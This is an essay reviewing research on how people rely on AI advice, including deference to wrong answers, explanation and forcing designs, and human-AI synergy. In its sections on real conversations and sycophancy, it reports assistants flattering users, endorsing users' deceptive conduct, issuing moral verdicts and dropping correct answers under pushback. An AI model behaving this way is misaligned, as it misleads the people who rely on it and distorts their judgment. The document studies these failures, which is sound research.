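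Three of the experiments paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for "I don't know". In the first, paid participants without AI got 33 per cent right and declined to answer 21 per cent, losing a little over a cent per question. Those with AI got 17 per cent right and declined 2 per cent, losing more than six cents per question. The payments did lead people to ask for advice less often and get more answers right than unpaid participants with the same advice. In the next experiment, where a reminder of the payments came with every question, the rate of declining with AI rose from 2 to 8 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without AI.

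Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but AI and money affected that willingness more or less independently. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to decline but not their capacity to do so, which fits the finding that even a few cents restored some of the willingness.

### Outside the laboratory

Evidence from ordinary use is thinner, because nobody randomises the advice and there is often no known right answer to compare it with. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer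 than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people asked about relationships or how to live. In some cases Claude gave definite moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account, and in others it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

Sharma's figure of one in a thousand and the 80 per cent in Shaw and Nave's experiment measure different things. A student who copies a wrong answer to a puzzle has relied too much on AI without being disempowered in Sharma's sense. The conversations also show only what people typed, so a user who ignored Claude's verdict on her sister looks much like one who acted on it. Two other findings are more relevant to whether people notice the problem. Disempowerment potential became more common over the period studied, and users gave higher ratings to conversations that had more of it. If people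 enjoy the conversations in which they hand over their judgment, they have little reason to become more cautious.

### Why people accept bad advice

The simplest explanation is that people want to save effort. This fits the findings that people who enjoy hard thinking resist faulty advice somewhat better, and that payment helps. It also predicts that people in a hurry will rely on the assistant more, but Shaw and Nave's second experiment doesn't support this. Half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the chat no more often than the others (50 against 54 per cent of trials) and followed faulty advice about as often (72 against 75 per cent). Time pressure mainly hurt those who resisted, since more of them rejected the assistant's answer and then failed to find the right one.

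The film questions are a bigger problem for the laziness explanation. The easiest response to a question about a cartoon turtle is to leave the box empty, but participants who had to request the advice did extra work instead. Laziness also doesn't explain why they felt more confident afterwards.

Fluent language may also make an answer look better founded than it is. Freire and colleagues describe people who take articulate text as evidence of a mind, and such people may well take it as evidence of knowledge too. A search engine may return pages that contradict each other, whereas a chatbot gives one answer in a steady tone. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a 2026 paper on chain of thought (the intermediate steps that some models write out before answering), warns that seeing these steps can make users more confident and more willing to defer. It adds that people tend to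 take success at one task as a sign of general competence. That inference is fair for a human colleague, whose abilities usually go together, but not for a language model.

The gap between conversations and bare hints in Jones and colleagues' third experiment is the best support for this explanation, but it is ambiguous. Conversations contain reasons as well as fluent prose, and people ought to be moved by reasons. Participants also showed some ability to tell true advice from false in conversation, but none with bare hints, where they were no more likely to accept true advice than false. Discussion seems to make bad advice both more persuasive and easier to catch. As for style, opening with flattery was the only tactic that predicted success regardless of what the participant had said first. But GPT-5 flattered people in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for the older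 GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and it was still very persuasive.

The evidence is strongest for missing feedback, because withholding feedback removed the effect of an advisor's record in two experiments. Feedback is also often missing in ordinary life. People mostly ask about things they don't know. They learn months later whether advice about a diet or a career was good, and even then they can't tell how much of the outcome was due to the advice. They may never learn whether advice about a quarrel with a friend was good.

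But feedback has limits too. Shaw and Nave's assistant was right half the time, at random, so participants could learn from its record to be suspicious but not which answers to suspect. To find that out, they had to solve the puzzle themselves. They could do this by checking that a five-cent ball and a $1.05 bat cost $1.10, but nobody can work out the colour of a turtle by thinking harder. The experiment also introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't separate their effects.

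These explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes. But they all have to account for the fact that people trust these systems from the start. In the fourth of Jones and colleagues' experiments, 83 per cent of participants who disagreed with GPT-5 on the first question switched to its answer, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting a language model, and lose that trust only when something shows them that it was wrong.

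### Whether following the machine is the rational thing to do

All these experiments are open to the objection that the researchers made the AI fail far more often than it normally would, and then treated people's trust in it as a defect. If an advisor is usually better than you are, you should usually follow it, even though you will sometimes make mistakes as a result. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy.

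Their own results support the complaint more than they acknowledge. The assistant in the first experiment was wrong on about half the puzzles, but people who had it averaged about 51 per cent correct over both kinds of trial, compared with 45.8 per cent for those who worked alone. It helped because, at 50 per cent, it was slightly more accurate than they were. Unpaid participants in the third experiment also did better with the assistant available, getting 49.6 per cent right, compared with 42.4 per cent on a puzzle without it. Only the paid group gained nothing (63.3 per cent with the assistant, 64.2 per cent without), because they were already more accurate than the assistant on their own.

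The case for always following advice is very strong when the advisor is good. Suppose a doctor is right on 60 per cent of a certain kind of yes-or-no question, an AI is right on 95 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, they disagree on average 41 times, with the AI right in 38 (0.95 × 40) and the doctor right in 3 (0.05 × 60). If she resists 30 per cent of the bad advice, as before, she gains 0.9 of a correct answer. To do better than she would by always following the AI, she must reject less than about 2.4 per cent (0.9/38) of the good advice, and few people are that discriminating.

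Marcoccia and colleagues say that their design deals with this objection, because deferring to a machine that is nearly always wrong cannot be sensible delegation. That is true given what the researchers knew, but the participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the machine fail. They could win or lose ten cents by answering, so it made sense to answer whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. Those who felt about 75 per cent sure were acting sensibly on a mistaken belief. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the advice is usually correct. If they did, that might not be a problem, since people who have just received a reliable answer do know the answer.

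The objection answers the charge that people are being foolish, but it does less to show that they can tell when to rely on AI. Deferring is rational only if the advisor is better at the kind of question at hand, and people trusted GPT-5 before they had any evidence that it was. They also kept following a model that had been wrong four times out of four when nobody told them so. People who defer for good reasons behave the same as people who defer because an answer sounds right, until the advisor gets worse. In these experiments, most people behaved as if they were deferring because the answer sounded right.

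A high average accuracy can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. A system that is right about 95 per cent of chest-pain patients may be wrong about nearly all of those whose blood the nurse drew too early. The doctor can't rely on the system's overall accuracy for those patients, and needs some sign that a particular patient is one of them.

Whether to rely on advice also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, not just on how often the advice is right. Suppose 2 per cent of the patients the system recommends discharging have a clot. Following the recommendation is then right 98 times in 100. But if missing a clot is more than 49 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan (0.98/0.02 = 49), the doctor should scan all of these patients, even though she would be right less often.

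The objection is most serious for the advisor model. If the doctor does best by always agreeing with the machine, keeping her as a check adds only a formal sign-off. If the machine is less reliable than that, she can improve on its advice only by being right about when to disagree. People in these experiments managed that to some extent when they were already confident, or when they were paid and given feedback on the correct answers. The doctor at one in the morning is unsure about her patient, and if she sends him home, she may never find out whether she was right.

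## Whether interaction designs can keep users thinking

A hospital can change what its system shows the doctor, even though nobody can give her more time or tell her tonight whether she is right. Supporters of the partner model expect people to make fewer mistakes with a system that explains its advice, holds back its answer or raises objections than with one that only makes recommendations. Researchers usually test such designs by making the system give some wrong answers and counting how many people follow them. A fair test also has to measure how much good advice people reject, how long they take, and whether they would use the system again.

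### Explanations and the effort of checking

In early studies, people made better decisions when the AI gave its reasons, which seemed to show that explanations help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people more likely to follow its advice would have improved their scores.

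They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from an American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's verdict.

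On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure got 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words got 88 per cent. Adding explanations produced no significant gain on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the losses roughly cancelled the gains.

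The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations were about five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the confidence figure. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less. The team also tried explanations that argued for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they didn't get more answers right, perhaps because they could doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer.

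Explanations from language models seem to have the same effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

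Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a case where explanations did help. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

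The highlighted route made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, 50-by-50 mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than a suggestion alone. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw that version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

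Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a weighing of costs and benefits. People check the AI when the effort seems worth it. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *B* the value of a right answer, *s* the effort of solving the problem alone and *v* the effort of checking the explanation. Someone who accepts the answer unchecked loses *qB* on average. Checking costs *v*, plus *s* in the cases where the AI turns out to be wrong and she has to solve the problem herself. So she should make the effort when

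min(*s*, *v* + *qs*) < *qB*

Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five, so that *qB* is 10 cents, and assign some invented values to effort. If a small maze takes two cents' worth of effort to solve, the user will solve it herself whatever the AI shows her, and the explanation changes nothing. If a large maze takes 15 cents' worth, she will accept a suggestion that comes without an explanation. If she can trace a highlighted route through the large maze with four cents' worth of effort, checking takes 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 cents' worth, which is less than 10, so she checks. If following written directions takes 12 cents' worth, checking takes 15 and she accepts the suggestion unchecked.

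This accounts for much of what Bansal's team found. To check the highlighted words in a review, people have to read the review, which was the original task, so the explanation saves no effort. But that doesn't account for people accepting more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Another reason is probably that people find reasons persuasive even when they don't examine them.

The account also depends on people's estimate of *q*. The maze participants had seen the AI make mistakes in practice rounds. People who trust a language model from the start, as most of those in Jones and colleagues' experiments did, may estimate *q* to be so low that even an easy check seems pointless.

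An easy check also helps only with errors that are visible in the explanation. A wrong route through a maze visibly crosses a wall, but the doctor could verify every reason the system gives for discharge and still not learn when the nurse drew the blood.

### Making people think first

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built three of them into an AI system. One made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

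For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI misidentified the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The table shows percentages and combines the three forcing designs, which did about equally well.

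| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17 | 35 | 33 |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance on the AI from 64 to 48 per cent. But on the meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestions, and across all the meals they did no better than people who saw the suggestions immediately.

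The AI was right for about three quarters of the meals. Judging from the overall figures, people who saw its suggestion at once must have picked the right ingredient in about 72 per cent of those meals, compared with about 67 per cent for people in the forcing designs. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five where the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time (5/24). The estimates are too rough to rely on the exact threshold, but an intervention that makes people more sceptical of everything becomes less useful as the AI improves.

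Experts who make their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice may miss out on good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion used its advice less, even though the AI was more accurate. Requiring doctors to enter their own estimate first protects their independent judgment, but they may then defend that estimate too stubbornly.

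Users didn't much like being made to think, although the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary implies. On five-point scales, they rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also gave them lower ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences could be due to chance. The evidence was clearer that individuals who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

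The designs may also favour people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, they made both choices correctly 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without. The gain for everyone else was too small to be sure of. On the easier choice of which ingredient to remove, the two groups gained almost equally. Buçinca and colleagues worry that designers could widen the gap between the groups by building for the people who least need help.

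### Evidence instead of a verdict

A forcing design delays the recommendation or hides it behind a button. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving the recommendation out. He imagines two friends with excellent judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When he described them at a talk, only three of more than a hundred people preferred Bluster.

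In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the machine behaves like Prudence. He argues that this fits how experts think. They use intuition to pick a few likely options, then look for evidence for or against each one. A recommendation interrupts this by fixing their attention on a single option. If the machine also explains its recommendation, the doctor has to work out why it reached that conclusion as well as what is wrong with her patient.

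Le's team built a version based on the "weight of evidence", a measure of how strongly a fact *x* supports a hypothesis *h*:

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* given *h*) / *P*(*x* given not *h*)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. In an invented example, 40 per cent of chest-pain patients with a clot have a sore calf, compared with 5 per cent of those without. The ratio is 8, so the weight of a sore calf is the base-10 logarithm of 8, or 0.90. A recent long flight is three times as common among patients with clots (0.48), and a normal electrocardiogram is only 0.4 times as common (−0.40). The weights add up to 0.98, so the three facts together multiply the odds of a clot by about 9.6. If 2 per cent of chest-pain patients have a clot, the odds rise from 1 to 49 to about 9.6 to 49, and the probability rises to roughly 16 per cent. Adding the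 weights assumes that the facts are independent of one another.

In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw that evidence but not the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction. The third group made better decisions than either of the others and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. It rejected slightly more of the AI's correct answers than the first group, but far fewer than the second.

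One drawback, seen in participants' written reasons, was that those who saw evidence for all three prices concentrated more on that evidence and less on what they already knew about houses. They may have been thinking harder, but about evidence the machine had selected. Le and colleagues recognise that some of this evidence could mislead. For instance, a clinician looking at a skin photograph should ignore dense hair even if the model gives it a lot of weight. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses.

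If the doctor proposed ruling out a heart attack, Prudence could help a good deal by showing that the early blood sample weakens her argument. But Prudence comments on the options people bring, so it wouldn't raise the possibility of a clot, which the doctor hasn't considered. The house-price system avoided this problem because there were only three possible answers and it displayed all of them. A hospital could include clots in a standard list of causes of chest pain, though somebody would have to compile it and keep it fairly short.

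Miller also limits his proposal to decisions of some importance that people make infrequently and have time to explore. The doctor's decision is important, but she makes a dozen like it in a night. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations. Nearly everyone at the talk chose Prudence, but they were choosing a friend to consult about a difficult decision, and none of them had to consult her throughout a shift.

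### Questions and objections from a language model

Unlike highlighted words and lists of evidence, a language model can respond to what a person has just said. The simplest design turns an explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry, Pat Pataranutaporn, Pattie Maes and colleagues had 204 people judge whether the reasoning in short statements was sound. Some got an AI's explanation of why a statement did or didn't follow, while others got the same point as a question. People who got questions were better at recognising unsound reasoning. That suits the partner model, but the question already pointed at the flaw, so somebody had to know where it was.

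Objections can also keep users thinking. In *"It makes you think"*, Ian Drosos, Advait Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people who used AI to help draw up shortlists in a spreadsheet. Half of them also saw "provocations", short texts that criticised the AI's suggestions and offered alternatives. These prompted some people to think more critically about the suggestions and their own way of working. People's reactions depended on how urgent and important the task was, and on whether they could act on the criticism. The study was too small, and relied too much on people's accounts of their own thinking, to show that provocations lead to better decisions.

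Shuai Ma and colleagues (2025) went further in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, testing a system in which a person and an AI each assessed separate aspects of a graduate school application, discussed where they disagreed, and could both revise their assessments. People relied on this system more appropriately than on an ordinary AI that explained its recommendations, and they made more accurate predictions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to treating AI as a real partner, and its result is encouraging. The task was neatly structured, though, because the application form already set out the aspects to discuss.

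Two other proposals rely on arguments from psychology and have not yet been tested with users. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose having several AI agents disagree openly, with one playing devil's advocate, so that the user has to judge between them. In *From Consumption to Reflection*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that people and language models are both biased toward whatever sounds coherent, so their errors compound. They propose adding short reflection steps where the risk seems highest and recording the assumptions.

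*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom pilot in a one-semester undergraduate statistics course in 2025, which gave students months to get used to ChatGPT as a thinking partner. Students first thought about a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, then reported what had changed in their thinking. The instructors set ChatGPT up to ask questions in a warm, Socratic style and graded students on how well they used it.

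The 14 students reported more confidence in all ten areas on a questionnaire about the course. They also rated themselves higher on eight of nine aspects of AI literacy, or seven after a correction for testing so many at once. Their scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not change significantly. Their average percentile fell from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions and rose from 33 to 36.5 for recognising assumptions, but both changes could easily be chance in so small a group.

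The students' 442 messages to ChatGPT are more informative than the scores. Zahra and colleagues saw students use ChatGPT in three ways. A few pasted in the question and took the answer. Some discussed ideas with it, such as the one who asked whether an outlier affects a sample of 12 more than a sample of 1,000. Most wrote their own answer and asked whether it was right, so they did some thinking but relied on ChatGPT to check it. The model encouraged this by ending many replies with a question such as "Does that make sense?", to which students typed a short yes and moved on.

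The pilot had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the reported learning came from ChatGPT rather than from taking a statistics course. The students had also chosen a course that used AI, and one semester is a short time to change how someone reasons. Still, the pilot shows fairly clearly that students won't necessarily treat a system as a thinking partner just because it is called one, or even because they are graded on doing so.

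### When the partner agrees too easily

Opponents of the partner model can also argue that conversation makes the problem worse. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, wrong advice swayed more people when it came in conversation than when it came as a bare hint. A partner that talks with the doctor all night may win more of her trust than it deserves, perhaps mainly by agreeing with her.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can result from training on human approval. Suppose two replies are equally good, but one agrees with the user and people prefer it 60 per cent of the time. A standard method of converting such choices into scores rates the agreeable reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The textbook form of this training then multiplies the odds of producing that reply by *e* to the power of 0.41/β, where β sets how closely the model must stick to its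 earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give either reply ends up giving the agreeable one about 98 per cent of the time, far more often than people preferred it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for the mild preference. It reports sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. It also reports that both people and the models developers train to predict people's preferences sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

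In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o more flattering to users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users in trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

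How much sycophancy researchers find depends on what they count. In *SycEval*, Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answer to suit the challenger in 58 per cent of cases. Three quarters of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, which is hardly sycophancy, but in 15 per cent of all cases the model abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Those models are now out of date, but in Maier and colleagues' more recent charity experiment, ChatGPT still usually affirmed what the user was inclined to do, so newer models aren't obviously free of sycophancy.

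In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives, those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

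*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) presents the most awkward findings for the partner model. It compared chatbots that agreed with people's political views with chatbots that challenged them. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so. Objections can therefore moderate people's views, but people preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, while they saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

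A sycophantic partner is also a poor check on the doctor's judgment. Suppose she is right 80 per cent of the time, and the machine agrees with 95 per cent of her correct judgments and 85 per cent of her mistaken ones. When it agrees with her, the probability that she is right rises only from 80 to about 82 per cent. She may well feel much more confident than that, because a second source seems to have confirmed her opinion. A machine that objected to everything would be no more informative, although it might at least prompt her to recheck the patient's notes.

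### Why people may prefer the answer machine

People who choose the answer machine may be making a sensible choice about their time, though they may also be lazy or like to be flattered. A 30-second wait before each of 100 answers adds up to 50 minutes. If five of those answers are wrong, and the wait helps as much as forcing did in the meal experiment, where people got 27 per cent of such cases right instead of 8, the user avoids about one mistake. That would be worth the wait if the mistake was sending home a man with a clot, but not if it was about a recipe or a film title, which is closer to what most people usually ask about.

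Providers could therefore reserve questions and objections for decisions where a mistake would be serious and the user can do something about it. This is Horvitz's problem of when to interrupt, made harder because the provider's usual measures of success, ratings and repeat visits, favour a chatbot that agrees with the user. In the study of real conversations with Claude, users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential to distort their judgment. Xu and colleagues blame a commercial belief that the best product is the one with no friction, but if only one company abandons that belief, it may lose its users to a competitor.

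A hospital can resist more easily because it chooses the system for its doctors and can judge it by what happens to patients. It could add known errors to practice cases and record how many errors a doctor catches with each design, how much good advice she rejects, and how long she takes. Participants in the maze and meal experiments used their systems for only 15 or 20 minutes, and a question that makes a doctor stop and think in the first week may no longer do so by the tenth, so the hospital should repeat the test after several months. People using a chatbot at home have nobody to run such tests for them, so they depend on the provider to measure something other than whether they enjoyed the conversation.

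## Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone

A hospital that tests several designs to see which helps its doctors most should also test the machine alone on the same cases. Suppose doctors alone get 60 per cent of diagnoses right, doctors with the machine 75 per cent, and the machine alone 90 per cent. The company selling the machine could truthfully say that it makes doctors better, but patients would have reason to question the doctor's involvement, because the machine is more accurate alone.

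Researchers call it augmentation when a person with AI does better than the person alone, and synergy when the two together do better than either alone. Augmentation is enough where the law requires a person to decide. But people who praise human-machine partnership usually mean synergy, since without it one could use whichever does better alone.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

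*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are), with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

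| Person with AI, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, on decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, on creation tasks | 0.19 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

The AI helped people a good deal, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the pair did together. The experimenters knew which was stronger only because they had measured both. A hospital that hasn't done so might still prefer the pair, to avoid relying on the weaker one alone.

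In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The positive figure for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration with a lot of routine filling in, which a person can leave to the machine.

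In more than 95 per cent of these systems, the AI supplied its input and a person made the final decision. The results therefore apply to AI as an advisor and provide little evidence about AI as a partner. The experimenters had already framed the questions, so the AI had little chance to help by pointing out that a question was the wrong one to ask. The analysis also excludes tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, which may be the tasks where a partner is most useful.

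### Choosing between two answers

In one of the pooled experiments, people who used an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69 per cent.

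If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, then in 1,000 reviews both are right on about 401 (0.73 × 0.55) and both are wrong on about 122. They disagree on the other 477, and the AI is right in about 328 of those. If their answer stands whenever they agree, the person contributes only by choosing between the two answers in these 477 cases.

To beat the AI's 730 correct answers, the person has to add more than 329 to the 401 they agree on, which means siding with the right answer in more than 69 per cent of the disagreements. The observed result of 690 implies that people managed about 289, or 60 per cent. That is better than chance, so they had some ability to tell which answer was right. But siding with the AI every time would have got 69 per cent of the disagreements right, and always choosing correctly would have taken the pair to 878.

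When the same experimenters had people identify birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 and the pair 90. If we treat each bird as a choice between two answers, people had to pick the right one more than 61 per cent of the time when they disagreed with the AI to improve on their own score, and they did so about 86 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust a machine's answer. That seems plausible, and it would weaken the case for using AI as an advisor, because the people who most need advice would be the worst at using it.

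People may get better at choosing when to rely on an AI if they have a chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions with no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on whether participants' answers were right. When the AI explained its answers, synergy tended to be positive if people also got feedback (*g* = 0.30, though zero was still plausible) and was clearly negative if they didn't (*g* = −0.31).

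None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. But the difference fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people discounted a bad advisor only when they learned the right answers. The emergency doctor's situation is much closer to the experiments without feedback.

### The same pattern with generative AI

The systems in the 2024 analysis were mostly classifiers and predictors from before ChatGPT became common. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported in *AutoAnalysis* on experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI system, from another developer, found no wrong numbers in 30 papers, but two AI systems can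 miss the same errors.

The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), and smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which is a common sign that disappointing results go unpublished. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, which is needed to show whether the person added anything to the machine. In those 171, the pair again did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without the most unusual experiments). The experiments used different tasks and the margins of error overlap, so the two averages don't establish that pairs are getting worse. But better models have evidently not produced synergy on their own.

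### Dividing the work

Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. They tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this finding as an idea for new experiments to test. The 2024 analysis contained only three experiments that fixed the division of work beforehand, and their average effect was positive (0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on.

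There is good reason to expect that dividing the cases between a person and an AI will help. A person who reviews every answer has to recognise the AI's mistakes one at a time. Dividing the cases removes that task, but someone has to know in advance which kinds of case each handles better.

Learning to defer is a way of having the machine work this out. Developers train a system on past cases that include the correct answers and also the answers people gave. The system learns to answer and to estimate where a person would do better. For a new case *x*, it hands over the decision when

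expected human error on *x* + cost of the person's time < expected machine error on *x*

Suppose that 1,000 patients come in with chest pain, and that nurses drew blood too early from 100 of them. The machine is right for 95 per cent of the ordinary patients but only 40 per cent of those tested too early. The doctor is right for 85 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second. Alone, the machine gets 895 patients right and the doctor 845. If the machine handles the ordinary patients and passes the others to the doctor, together they get 855 + 80 = 935 right. This is synergy, because the pair does better than either alone, even though the doctor is less accurate overall and sees only a tenth of the patients.

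The calculation holds only if the machine can identify the early patients. To do that, it needs the time of the blood test in its data and enough past cases to learn what that time means. If the time appears only in a nurse's note that the system doesn't read, it can't distinguish the early patients from the rest of the 1,000 and defers on the wrong ones. The doctor and the machine also never discuss a patient, so this arrangement is more a division of labour than a partnership.

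*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI read chest X-rays more accurately than 78 per cent of the radiologists on one measure, yet showing them its readings did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave those readings too little weight. Seeing the AI's readings helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and did harm when the AI's confidence was low. Rajpurkar therefore proposed letting the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's reading only when they are in doubt.

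Whether a person and an AI do better together than alone depends on whether the AI is right when it is confident, and recent results on language models are discouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. They chose questions that AI models often got wrong, to leave room for people to contribute. Committees of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time.

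The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to take would have scored 78 per cent. If the errors had been independent, the 12.7 per cent would have been about 22 per cent (0.625 × 0.347), so people and the model tend to get the same questions wrong. The calculation for the fake reviews is probably too generous for the same reason. Even so, a person's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, so a person was a better second opinion than another model.

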